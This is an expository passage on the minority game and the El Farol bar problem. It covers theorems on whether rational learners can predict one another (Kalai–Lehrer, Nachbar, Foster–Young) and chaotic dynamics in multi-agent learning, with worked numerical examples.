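Savit and colleagues explain the large swings at small α by following a single history, 01. The first time it comes up, the agents split roughly evenly. If side 1 wins, every table with a 1 in the row for 01 gains a point, so when 01 next appears, an agent chooses side 1 unless both its tables have a 0 in that row. About three-quarters of the agents, or 76 out of 101, therefore choose side 1 and lose. Tables with a 0 in that row then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the cycle restarts.

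The losing crowd can form on either side, so the mean of *D* stays near zero and the agents find nothing to exploit. But when Savit and colleagues ran the game with *m* = 4, the last five winning sides gave some information about the next one, although the last four, which were all the agents could remember, gave none. The agents' own choices had created this pattern. Longer memories can therefore be an advantage. When Challet and Zhang mixed agents with memories of one to ten rounds in a population of 1,001, those with longer memories won more often, although the gain levelled off at about six rounds.

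In *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*, Johnson, Hart and Hui calculate the volatility by grouping agents by the table they are using. Agents using the same table form a crowd, and those using its exact opposite form an anti-crowd. If 20 agents use one table and 15 use its opposite, 15 from each group cancel out whatever the history, and only the remaining five contribute to the swing.

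Hart and Johnson give formulas that make this concrete. For *m* = 2, eight of the 16 tables are enough to reproduce the game's main features. Any two of the eight are either exact opposites or agree in exactly two rows. If each agent draws two of them at random, it holds the currently best table with probability 1 − (7/8)², or 15/64, and uses the worst only if it drew that table twice, which has probability 1/64. For 101 agents the expected numbers are:

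| Opposite tables, ranked by points | Crowd | Anti-crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 23.7 | 1.6 | 22.1 |
| 2nd and 7th | 20.5 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| 3rd and 6th | 17.4 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| 4th and 5th | 14.2 | 11.0 | 3.2 |

Each difference acts like a block of agents that all choose the same side, and it adds a quarter of its square to the variance of the number of agents on one side. The four contributions add up to about 209, so the standard deviation is 14.5, nearly three times the coin-flip figure. This assumes that a popular table's opposite is always unpopular. If the opposite were equally likely to have any rank, the standard deviation would be 10.2, still twice the coin-flip figure.

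Longer memories allow more tables, so fewer agents hold the best one, and some hold only poor ones and form anti-crowds. In simulations with *m* = 5, Hart and Johnson found that the opposite of the most popular table was often popular too, so the two groups' choices largely cancelled out. With much longer memories, hardly any two agents share a table or hold exact opposites, and the population behaves as if each agent flipped its own coin.

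This account also explains why extra options can hurt. An agent with many tables is seldom stuck with a bad one, so anti-crowds shrink. Challet and Zhang gave 1,001 agents between two and nine tables each, and agents tended to do worse as the number rose. The researchers also periodically replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. Fluctuations fell when each copy had one table changed at random. With exact copies, the population filled up with near-identical players and the waste became enormous.

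### Playing with a false history

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna tested whether the agents' performance depends on finding patterns in past results. Each round, all the agents saw the same randomly invented history, but they still scored their tables against the sides that actually won. With 101 agents, the volatility curve was the same as with real histories, including the minimum below the coin-flip benchmark. When each agent saw a different invented history, the results matched coin flips. Cavagna concluded that the agents need shared information, true or false, and that the model leaves no room for forecasting based on an understanding of the past.

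Savit replied that the two versions had fundamentally the same dynamics and information structure. *Minority Game*, which quotes the reply, explains that a random history changes the order in which the tables' rows come up but not what follows each row.

Later work found that volatility does differ between games with real and random histories. Challet and Marsili, in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, agreed with Cavagna for α below the critical value, but found lower volatility with real histories above it. When one side is more likely to win after a given history, some histories come up more often than others. The agents then effectively face fewer histories, as if α were smaller. Ho, Man and colleagues, in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, simulated up to 3,232 agents and found that real histories gave higher volatility than random ones when α was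 below about 0.2. In that range, a real record tends to run through every history in turn, which keeps bringing the tables' scores back level, so agents switch more readily and crowd together more. Ho and colleagues think that 101 agents were too few to reveal this.

These corrections do not overturn Cavagna's central finding that a population can coordinate using a made-up record. The agents still learn, because the winning sides that determine their scores are real. They learn which table works best given how the other agents respond to a shared cue. A coloured light over the door would work as well as a list of past winners, but the cue must be shared, because private cues produce no common response to learn.

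Whether this knowledge helps depends on α. In Savit and colleagues' simulations with 101 agents, some agents won significantly more than half their rounds when *m* was 6 or more, but none did with shorter memories. Learning can even hurt agents in the crowded conditions at small α. *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model* reports that agents with access to the highest-scoring strategies do worse there than agents without them. The agents without these strategies play more or less at random and profit when the others crowd together.

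### Back to the bar

Crowding also accounts for swings in versions of the bar closer to Arthur's. Johnson and colleagues simulated a bar where each agent holds *s* different predictors from a pool of *V*, and estimated that the *r*-th most popular predictor has about

*N* × (*s*/*V*) × (1 − *s*/*V*)^(*r* − 1)

users. For 100 people with six predictors each from a pool of 60, that means groups of about 10, 9, 8 and so on. If each group goes or stays home as a block, with a 60% chance of going, the standard deviation of attendance is about 11, against 4.9 for independent choice and 12.8 in Zambrano's rerun. The numbers here are illustrative, so the resemblance to the rerun is only suggestive, but in Johnson and colleagues' own simulations the crowd estimate fitted well and the assumption of independence did not.

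*Shedding light on El Farol* connects the El Farol problem exactly to the minority game for one family of strategies. Challet and colleagues reduce each past attendance to whether it was above or below capacity, and give agents lookup tables with "go" or "stay home" in each row. If the share of "go" entries equals capacity divided by population (60% for Arthur's bar), the fluctuations behave as in the minority game and the critical value is again 0.3374. For 100 people, this is about 34 histories, or roughly five weeks of memory. Arthur's predictors used exact attendance figures, so this result does not predict how his original program behaves. The rule for choosing among strategies also matters. In *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Cohen and Restrepo (2023) find that different rules organise attendance through different mechanisms, and that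 a suitable evolutionary rule makes persistent overcrowding or emptiness less likely.

In the bar problem, unlike the symmetric minority game, the agents' tables may give "go" too often or too seldom for the bar's capacity. Challet and colleagues show that even a small mismatch, of the order of 1/√(2^*m*), changes the collective behaviour. They simulated a bar with 60 places and tables that gave "go" half the time, so that a population of 120 would match capacity. With a two-week memory, average attendance stayed at 60 for a range of populations around 120, so the average did not reveal that agents did worse than people choosing at random when the population was close to 120. A slight mismatch in either direction reduced the swings in attendance.

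## Proofs about whether learners can predict one another

The agents in the bar and the minority game follow crude rules, and those rules might be why they fail to predict one another. Game theorists have asked whether ideal reasoners would do better. Their theorems are about players who play the same game repeatedly, remember every past move and have unlimited time to think. These players only have to forecast the probabilities of each other's next action, given everything that has happened so far, rather than the action itself. If Ben tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go to the bar, Ana predicts him perfectly by giving each outcome a probability of one half.

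### Beliefs with a grain of truth

A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about the opponent's strategy. A strategy here is a plan for how to act after every possible history of play. After each round, the player multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the opponent's actual move, then rescales the results to add up to one.

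Suppose Ana gives 99% to the hypothesis that Ben tosses a coin every night to decide whether to go, and 1% to the hypothesis that he goes on odd nights only. If Ben does go on odd nights only, ten nights multiply the odds of that hypothesis by 2^10, or 1,024, and Ana's 1% becomes 91%. After 15 nights it is 99.7%. If she had given that hypothesis 0%, no evidence would have raised its probability.

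Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a general version of this for players who know their own payoffs and maximise their expected payoffs in an infinitely repeated game. The proof assumes what game theorists call a "grain of truth", which means that every player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. The players' forecasts then converge to the true probabilities. Each player is then choosing a best response to a nearly correct forecast, so play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

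The opponents may be learning too, because a hypothesis can describe someone who learns. The grain of truth, which is the prior probability *w* that a forecaster gives to the truth, can also be very small. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) cite a bound in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* on a Bayesian forecaster's total error, and it grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. Reducing *w* from one in a hundred to one in a million therefore only triples the bound.

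Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) retell Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. In each round a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players consider only plans to cooperate until a certain round and then defect for ever, switching earlier if the other defects first. If Ana thinks Ben will very probably start defecting in round 20, her best plan may be to defect from round 19. The best responses to beliefs about these plans are plans of the same type, so each player's prior can include the plan the other will actually follow.

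### Why such beliefs are hard to find

Few sets of strategies are closed in this way. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, first pointed out that no forecasting rule works against every opponent. For any rule, there is an opponent who always goes left when the rule gives "left" a probability of one half or less, and always goes right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. A prior therefore has to concentrate on a smaller set of strategies, such as all those that look back at most five rounds.

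Nachbar required the set of plans to be neutral, which means roughly that membership doesn't depend on the payoffs and that the set includes trivial variants of its members, such as the same plan with the two actions swapped. A player who considered a plan but not its mirror image could be wrong forever without noticing a simple pattern. Nachbar proved that, for many games, no beliefs about a neutral set allow players to learn to predict every opponent whose plan is in the set while also giving each player a best response in the set.

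Matching pennies shows why. Ana and Ben each show heads or tails, and Ana wins if the faces match while Ben wins if they differ. Suppose Ana's best response to her beliefs were a plan in the set that involves no randomness. Ben could beat it in every round by working out which face it prescribes and showing the other. His plan is a trivial variant of Ana's, so it belongs to the set too. But Ana could break even on average by tossing a coin. She would choose her plan only if she were so convinced Ben would not use the plan that beats it that she could not learn to predict him if he did.

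When players consider all opponents with a five-round memory, their best response needs a memory longer than five rounds. The minority game was similar in that agents who remembered four rounds left a pattern that only agents with a longer memory could detect. In the version published in 1997, Nachbar concluded that in many games each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not play.

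Nachbar claimed only that caution in choosing a prior does not rule out failures of prediction, not that failure is certain or even likely. Norman (2022) replied in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, rather than every plan in the set. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games, such as the drivers' choice of a side of the road.

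### Matching pennies for private prizes

The arguments so far depend on which priors are reasonable. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) removes that dependence by showing that in some games prediction fails whatever the players believe and however they learn.

Their example begins with matching pennies for a dollar. If both players value money in proportion to its amount, the only equilibrium is for each to show heads half the time. Both can work this out, so each predicts the other's probabilities perfectly. Foster and Young then changed the prizes:

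| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana shows heads** | Ben buys Ana an ice cream cone | Ana buys Ben a coke |
| **Ana shows tails** | Ana buys Ben a bag of chips | Ben buys Ana a milk shake |

Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for it. They play once a day, and for the moment they care only about that day's result.

Suppose Ben has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails would come next in the pattern. Ana forecasts tails and shows tails to match it. But if Ben predicts well, he foresees this and shows heads, which makes her forecast wrong. Any pair of definite choices fails in the same way, because the losing player would have switched after a correct forecast. For both to predict well, at least one must randomise and the other must know the odds.

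A strictly rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent between the two actions. Suppose the record leads Ben to forecast that Ana will show heads with probability 0.127. Writing *u* for the value that Ben places on an outcome, he is indifferent only if

0.127 × *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 × *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 × *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 × *u*(buy shake).

The left side is what Ben expects from heads, and the right side is what he expects from tails. Suppose his tastes are a random draw from a continuous range. Once three of the four values are fixed, only one exact number for the fourth satisfies the equation, and the probability of drawing that number is zero. A different forecast would give a different equation, but only finitely many records, and hence forecasts, are possible by any given day, so the probability that Ben is ever indifferent is still zero. The same is true of Ana,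 so on any given day at least one of them is forecasting badly.

Foster and Young credit this form of argument to the economist James Jordan, who showed in 1993 that short-sighted players effectively cannot learn a mixed equilibrium, whatever they believe. They also use the game to illustrate Nachbar's difficulty. If Ana and Ben each think the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, on almost every day each finds one face slightly better and shows it with certainty. Each shows heads on some days and tails on others, so neither is following a strategy the other had thought possible.

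### The theorem and its assumptions

Players who care about the future have more ways to learn. They can probe each other's reactions or reward predictable behaviour, and Foster and Young's theorem covers them as well. Let *p*ₜ be the probability of heads that a player forecasts for day *t*, and *q*ₜ the probability with which the opponent actually intends to show heads. The player learns to predict if the mean-square error

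[(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + … + (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)²] / *t*

goes to zero as *t* grows, in almost every course the game might take. This definition permits occasional mistakes. Errors of 0.5 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on average away to nothing, whereas the same error on every tenth day keeps the average at 0.025.

The theorem concerns a finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses all the actions with positive probability. Before play begins, a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, is added to each payoff, and each player learns only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, and they may discount the future at any rate and forecast by any rule based on observed actions. If the range is small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not settle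 close to a Nash equilibrium. According to the published abstract, at least one player's forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

The proof assumes that both players learn to predict. There must then be a long run of days on which both forecasts are nearly exact. Since one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, neither can expect much more than zero from then on. If Ana were nearly certain to show heads on one of those days, Ben would foresee it, win that day and toss coins afterwards, earning noticeably more than zero. Both players must therefore randomise on every day of the run, which means Ana must be indifferent between showing heads on all those days and showing tails on all of them. If the run is long enough, later payoffs hardly matter, and making heads slightly more valuable would make her prefer it. So indifference again requires the payoff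 to equal one exact number, which has probability zero.

The theorem does not rule out perfect prediction in some games, such as the one-seat bar. That game has equilibria without randomness, and if Ana always goes and Ben always stays home, each predicts the other perfectly. A corollary covers every finite game, but only if the random additions to the payoffs follow a normal distribution. Because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, the additions can turn the game into something close to matching pennies, so prediction fails with a positive but possibly small probability.

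The result also requires uncertainty about payoffs, as the game for a dollar shows. In a later survey, *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, Young (2016) notes that the result can fail if the payoffs must come from a finite or even a countable list, because players can then tailor their forecasts to the list. Young considers the assumption of uncertain payoffs realistic, since people can at best know a range for what others want.

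Strict rationality is harder to defend. Young sees little or no evidence that people optimise exactly, and the argument fails if the assumption is relaxed slightly. Suppose heads is worth 0.01 more than tails to Ben. A strictly rational Ben always shows heads, but an approximately rational one might randomise, showing heads 55% of the time. Ana can then learn his odds without any equation having to hold exactly.

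Foster and Young stress that an outside observer may still find regular averages when the players have difficulty predicting one another. Their example is fictitious play, in which each player expects the opponent to choose each move as often as in the past. In matching pennies, the overall share of heads converges to one half, as in the equilibrium, so an observer can forecast it accurately. Each player's forecast of the opponent's next move also approaches one half, but that move is almost always certain to be heads or certain to be tails, so the forecast keeps missing the true probability by about 0.5.

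### Learners that test and replace hypotheses

Foster and Young later used approximate rationality to build learners that do reach equilibrium. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003), players hold hypotheses about one another, test them against recent behaviour and replace those that fail. In a simple version that Young describes, each player picks a hypothesis at random, for example that the opponent shows heads 30% of the time, and plays an approximate best response to it. Now and then the player tests the hypothesis by recording the opponent's next *s* moves. The player draws a new hypothesis at random only if the observed frequency differs from the current hypothesis by more than a set tolerance.

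With *s* = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.05, a player would reject a true hypothesis of 50% heads in about one test in 600. For any finite game, a large enough sample and a small enough tolerance keep the players close to a Nash equilibrium in nearly all rounds. If they slowly enlarge the sample and tighten the tolerance, their behaviour converges to the set of equilibria.

These players are inductive agents in almost exactly Arthur's sense, but their success depends on luck as well as evidence. The tests remove bad hypotheses, and players keep drawing new ones at random until all of them hold a good one at the same time. If each player had a one-in-ten chance of drawing a good hypothesis, two players would succeed together once in 100 attempts, but the bar's 100 customers would succeed together once in 10^100. A long-run guarantee may therefore mean little for a large population. In *Learning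 with Hazy Beliefs*, the players are rational and predict well, but their beliefs have a small random component. They too learn to play arbitrarily close to equilibrium.

The economists Hart and Mas-Colell examined how much randomness and memory such results need. They call a learning rule "uncoupled" if it does not use the other players' payoffs, which is true of every agent described so far in the bar and the minority game. According to Schipper's *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015), they proved in 2003 that no deterministic uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, though some random ones do. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) added that randomness is not enough if a rule uses only a fixed number of the most recent rounds of play. Hypothesis testing avoids this limit because the player also remembers the current hypothesis, which is not part of the public record.

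### Averages without prediction

Other learners try only to avoid regret, not to reach a Nash equilibrium. A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by choosing it in every past round. In regret matching, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to those regrets.

Suppose that Ben goes to the one-seat bar on six of ten nights. Ana goes on five, meeting Ben on four of them, so her total payoff is −3. Going every night would have given her −2, and staying home every night would have given her 0, so her regrets are 1 for going and 3 for staying home. On the eleventh night she goes with probability 1/4.

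Young reports that this procedure eventually removes a player's regret no matter what the others do. If everyone uses it, the frequencies of their joint choices over time converge to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action based on a shared signal, and nobody gains by disobeying. For example, if one coin toss decides whether Ana or Ben goes to the bar, neither gains by ignoring the result. Each earns 0.5 a night on average, compared with zero if they toss separate coins. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that nobody would gain by committing to a single action before hearing the recommendation.

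Players who respond optimally to calibrated forecasts also approach equilibria of this kind. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, Ben goes on 30% of the nights when the forecast was 30%. Calibration is a much weaker achievement than learning to predict. If Ben alternates between going and staying home, a forecast of 50% every night is calibrated but is off by 50 percentage points every time.

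Ana and Ben also cannot predict their earnings from convergence to the set, because the set includes both the shared coin and the separate coins. Convergence constrains only their average behaviour, and their choices may keep changing from night to night.

Players may also have reason not to use these rules. If Ben is a learner, Ana can go to the bar every night until he learns to stay home, and then she has the seat to herself. Schipper calls this strategic teaching. If both players try it, both sit in a crowded bar. Schipper proves that for any uncoupled rule that leads to equilibrium in every game, there are games where a player would not want to adopt it when the others do. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, show that the gain from abandoning fictitious play or regret matching can be any multiple of the payoff from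 following it. Under certain conditions, they remove the incentive to deviate by making each agent punish the other for doing so. The agents must be able to observe each other's actions and payoffs. If they can't, no algorithm can limit the gain in some games.

### A shared oracle

Kalai and Lehrer's problem of finding a rich set of strategies with a grain of truth remained open for more than 20 years, because it is circular. If the strategies that Ben considers don't include Ana's best response, he can add it, but Meulemans and colleagues explain that this changes his forecasts and so may change his own best response. Ana then has to add Ben's new best response to the strategies she considers, which may change her own. Simulating each other doesn't help, because if Ana's program runs Ben's and Ben's runs Ana's, neither ever finishes.

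The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A program can ask it whether some program, possibly itself, will output "heads" with a probability above a given number. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below that number, and may answer at random if the two are equal. Consider a program that asks whether it is more likely than not to output heads, and then does the opposite. A definite yes or no would be wrong, as in the paradox where a system contradicts its predictor's announcement. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

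Leike used this device in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) to construct a large class of strategies that contains a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike, found that the earlier work had not fully stated or proved the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's own Bayesian players, and they supplied the proof. Their class contains every strategy a computer can carry out and best responses to beliefs about the class. Bayesian players who use this class in a known repeated game eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In unknown games, the guarantee applies to agents that use Thompson sampling, which means they draw a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act as if it were true.

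This does not contradict Foster and Young. A computer can calculate only countably many payoff tables, and together these have probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range.

No real computer can compute the oracle's answers. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a program can approximate a suitable oracle with answers that eventually become correct, but nobody can tell from the program's output how accurate the answers are so far. All the players must also consult the same oracle, and where several sets of mutual beliefs would be consistent, its answers determine which set they hold. Nachbar had argued that players who both optimise and predict must be partly coordinated before they start to learn, and here the shared oracle provides that coordination.

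### Agents that predict themselves

In the models above, a player forecasts the rest of the world and then chooses an action as if from outside it. Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, instead study agents whose hypotheses describe a whole universe that includes the agent. Such an agent forecasts its own actions as well as its observations, so it treats its choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, defection is the standard game-theoretic choice. An agent of this kind expects its copy to choose as it does, and cooperates because mutual cooperation leaves it better off than mutual defection.

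The grain-of-truth problem arises again here, because the universe now contains agents who are forecasting it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prediction model called the Reflective Universal Inductor lets agents reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same model. Agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, as when copies of the same agent cooperate.

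Resemblance helps less at a bar. Suppose Ana and Ben are exact copies who must choose the same probability *q* of going to the one-seat bar, with separate random draws. Each expects *q*(1 − *q*) − *q*², or *q* − 2*q*², which is highest at *q* = 1/4 and gives 1/8 of a point a night. They would earn zero in the mixed equilibrium, where *q* = 1/2. But at *q* = 1/4 the seat is empty on more than half of all nights. A shared coin toss would earn each of them four times as much, because it would always send exactly one of them to the bar.

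## Learning dynamics that never settle

Foster and Young's players can fail to predict each other even with unlimited time to think. Simpler learners shift towards whatever has done better. If a whole population does this by a fixed rule, its behaviour in one round determines its behaviour in the next, so mathematicians can study it as a dynamical system. Some populations settle down, some repeat a cycle, and others never repeat themselves.

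### Attractors and the forecast horizon

A dynamical system consists of a state, such as the share of people at the bar, and a rule that turns each state into the next. An attractor is a set of states that the system approaches from a range of starting points and then stays in. It may be a fixed point, where the same share turns up every week, or a cycle, where a few attendance figures recur in the same order. On a chaotic attractor the sequence of figures never repeats, and two runs that start from nearly the same state eventually differ as much as two runs with unrelated starts.

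The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which a small gap between two runs grows. A gap of δ becomes about δe^(λ*t*) after *t* rounds, for as long as it stays small. A negative exponent means that small differences die out, and a positive one is the usual sign of chaos. A forecast that starts with an error of δ stays within a tolerance of Δ for about

*t* = ln(Δ/δ) / λ rounds.

Suppose λ is 0.4 per week and the forecaster can accept an error of 10 percentage points. If the first measurement is off by 0.1 points, the forecast lasts between 11 and 12 weeks. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only 17 weeks. Even if the forecaster knows the rule and the starting point exactly, an ordinary computer rounds numbers to about 16 digits, and that rounding error grows past the accepted limit after about 86 weeks. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and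 Coordination via Game Decompositions*, warn that two computers that round differently can therefore produce different results for the same learning process.

### A crowd that overcorrects

In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) analysed how a very large crowd of drivers behaves when choosing repeatedly between two roads. Let *N* be the total traffic and *x* the share of it on the first road. Each driver's travel time is (1 − *b*)*Nx* on the first road and *bN*(1 − *x*) on the second, so the times are equal when *x* = *b*. This split is the Nash equilibrium, and it also minimises the drivers' total travel time.

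The drivers use multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm. Each driver keeps a weight for each road, multiplies it after every round by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's cost, and chooses a road with probability proportional to its weight. The learning rate ε is between 0 and 1. If everyone starts with the same weights, the share on the first road changes from *x* to

*x*′ = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*)e^(*a*(*x* − *b*))), where *a* = *N* ln(1/(1 − ε)).

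A large *a* can therefore mean fast learners or heavy traffic. The same equation describes a bar where *x* is the share of people who go, *b* is 0.6, and going is worse than staying home by an amount proportional to *x* − *b*. The evening in this bar gets steadily worse as the room fills, whereas in Arthur's bar it suddenly turns bad at 60 people.

The rule is easier to follow in log-odds, ℓ = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), because each week simply subtracts *a*(*x* − *b*) from them. Suppose attendance is slightly above *b*, at *b* + *d*. The log-odds then fall by *ad*. Near *b*, a small change in log-odds moves *x* by *b*(1 − *b*) times as much, so the deviation the following week is

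*d* × (1 − *ab*(1 − *b*)).

Deviations die out only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires *a* < 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)). For *b* = 0.6 the limit is 2/0.24, or about 8.3. Above it, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was correcting. With a learning rate of 1%, the crowd reaches the limit when *N* is about 830.

Starting from 50%, attendance in per cent goes as follows:

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
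|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***a* = 5** | 50.0 | 62.2 | 59.6 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| ***a* = 20** | 50.0 | 88.1 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 92.6 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 41.4 |

At *a* = 5 the crowd reaches the equilibrium almost at once. At *a* = 20 it soon falls into a four-week cycle of roughly 42%, 97%, 2% and 100%. This crowd never settles, but it isn't chaotic, so an observer who had watched for a few months could forecast every later week.

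At *a* = 30 the path looks irregular. Here are two runs that differ at the start by one person in a thousand:

| Week | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First run** | 50.0 | 16.9 | 33.9 | 71.8 | 79.2 | 77.2 | 1.9 |
| **Second run** | 50.1 | 17.0 | 33.3 | 74.3 | 83.6 | 60.4 | 57.7 |

The gap between the two runs, measured in log-odds, grows about 257-fold in the first 14 weeks, an average exponential rate of 0.4 per week. By week 17 the bar is almost empty in one run and more than half full in the other. Runs this short cannot prove that the dynamics are chaotic, because the path might still enter a long cycle.

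### Why the average still comes out right

Adding up the weekly changes in log-odds over *T* weeks gives

ℓ_T = ℓ_0 − *a* × (sum of *x* − *b* over the *T* weeks),

and rearranging this gives

average attendance − *b* = (ℓ_0 − ℓ_T) / (*aT*).

The log-odds rise only when attendance is below *b*, by less than *ab* a week, and fall only when it is above *b*, by less than *a*(1 − *b*). Once the crowd is in its usual range, the log-odds therefore stay within a band of width *a*, and average attendance over *T* weeks differs from *b* by at most 1/*T*. After 100 weeks the average is within one percentage point of 60%, whether the crowd has settled, cycled or moved chaotically. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the long-run average equals *b* for every value of *a* and every starting share strictly between 0 and 1.

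As in Arthur's simulation, an average of 60% is no evidence of learning. The cost of the swings shows up in the variance:

average total cost / lowest possible cost = 1 + (variance of *x*) / (*b*(1 − *b*)).

In the four-week cycle at *a* = 20, the variance is about 0.166, which makes total travel time about 69% higher than the minimum. If the two roads are identical (*b* = 0.5), the crowd's behaviour never becomes chaotic. Above *a* = 8 it alternates between two states. As *a* grows, nearly everyone takes one road one week and the other road the next, and total travel time rises to almost twice the minimum. An observer could forecast this pattern perfectly, even though it is about the least efficient way to use the roads.

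The swings also leave each driver with regret that averages *N* times the variance of *x* per round. The learning rate must shrink towards zero for multiplicative weights to guarantee that this regret disappears, but these drivers keep theirs constant.

### How much of this is chaos?

Chotibut and colleagues prove that when the roads are not identical, a large enough *a* always produces cycles of every length and Li–Yorke chaos. This is a precise but fairly weak notion of chaos. It requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close and move apart again, infinitely often. Fogel and colleagues, by contrast, could only look for chaos statistically in their simulated bar.

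A Li–Yorke chaotic crowd can still be predictable from almost any starting point. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier result that if *b* is a fraction *k*/*n* in lowest terms and *a* is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of length *n*. Since 0.6 is 3/5, a bar with fast enough learners would end up in a five-week cycle. Chaotic starting points would still exist, but the probability of picking one at random would be zero.

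At other settings, irregular motion is typical. The paper gives numerical evidence, backed by a topological argument, for one such case near *a* = 31.05 and *b* = 0.375, which is the same as *b* = 0.625 with the options swapped. From almost any starting point, attendance then falls within each range with a definite long-run frequency. An observer can use this distribution, called a natural invariant measure, to calculate average cost and regret, but cannot predict the path beyond a short horizon.

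This distribution forecast can depend on the starting point. With *a* = 26 and *b* = 0.3868, some starting points lead the crowd into a four-round cycle and others into a six-round cycle. Both cycles have an average of *b*, but their costs can differ, so an observer who doesn't know the starting point can be sure only of the average.

### Mixed crowds and changing learning rates

In the models so far, all agents learn at the same speed and start with the same beliefs. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions in a model inspired by the bar, where each type of agent has its own learning rate and starting probabilities. Chaos remains possible, and the time-average of total attendance still converges to the equilibrium, although a single type's average may not.

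Variety does not help more because all types' log-odds move in the same direction at the same time. Every week, each type's log-odds fall by its own *a* times the same quantity, total attendance minus *b*, so fast learners differ from slow ones only in how far they move. Differences in starting beliefs never wear off, but they don't make anyone respond to a crowded week by going more often.

Another remedy is to let agents adjust their learning rates. Such rules help in small games. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) studies agents who compare how two options have done on average. If one is clearly better, they take small steps towards it to avoid overshooting. If the two look alike, they take larger steps to find out more. The paper proves that Li–Yorke chaos persists in large crowds.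 Long-run averages are a poor guide to step size because a crowd that swings wildly around the equilibrium makes the two options look alike, so agents take larger steps. The proof assumes that learning rates stay above some minimum, so it does not cover agents who eventually almost stop learning.

*Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023) studies the same kind of game with agents that discount past experience. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) summarises this line of work, reporting that complex behaviour survives several changes to the learning rule, but that discounting the past can avoid chaos under certain conditions.

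### Games with random payoffs

A single number describes the state of a crowd choosing between two options. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) studied much larger problems, in which two players each had 50 possible moves and fixed payoff tables filled with random numbers. Describing the probabilities with which both players choose their moves takes 98 numbers.

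The players learn by experience-weighted attraction, a rule that fits people's behaviour in simple experimental games reasonably well. Each player has a score, or attraction, *Q* for every move. In the version that Galla and Farmer used, the player updates it by

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + the move's expected payoff against the opponent's current probabilities,

and then plays each move with probability proportional to e^(β*Q*). The number α is the rate of forgetting. At α = 0.01, a payoff loses half its influence in about 69 rounds. The number β is the intensity of choice. At β = 0 all moves are equally likely, and at a very high β the player nearly always picks the move with the highest score. When α is 0, the rule is multiplicative weights again, with payoffs in place of costs.

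The correlation between the players' payoffs also matters. At −1, whatever one player wins the other loses, and at 0 their payoffs are unrelated. Galla and Farmer found that play usually settled down when the correlation was close to −1 and memories were short, but usually not when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. The motion was most complicated with long memories and a correlation of about −0.6, and they could not explain why.

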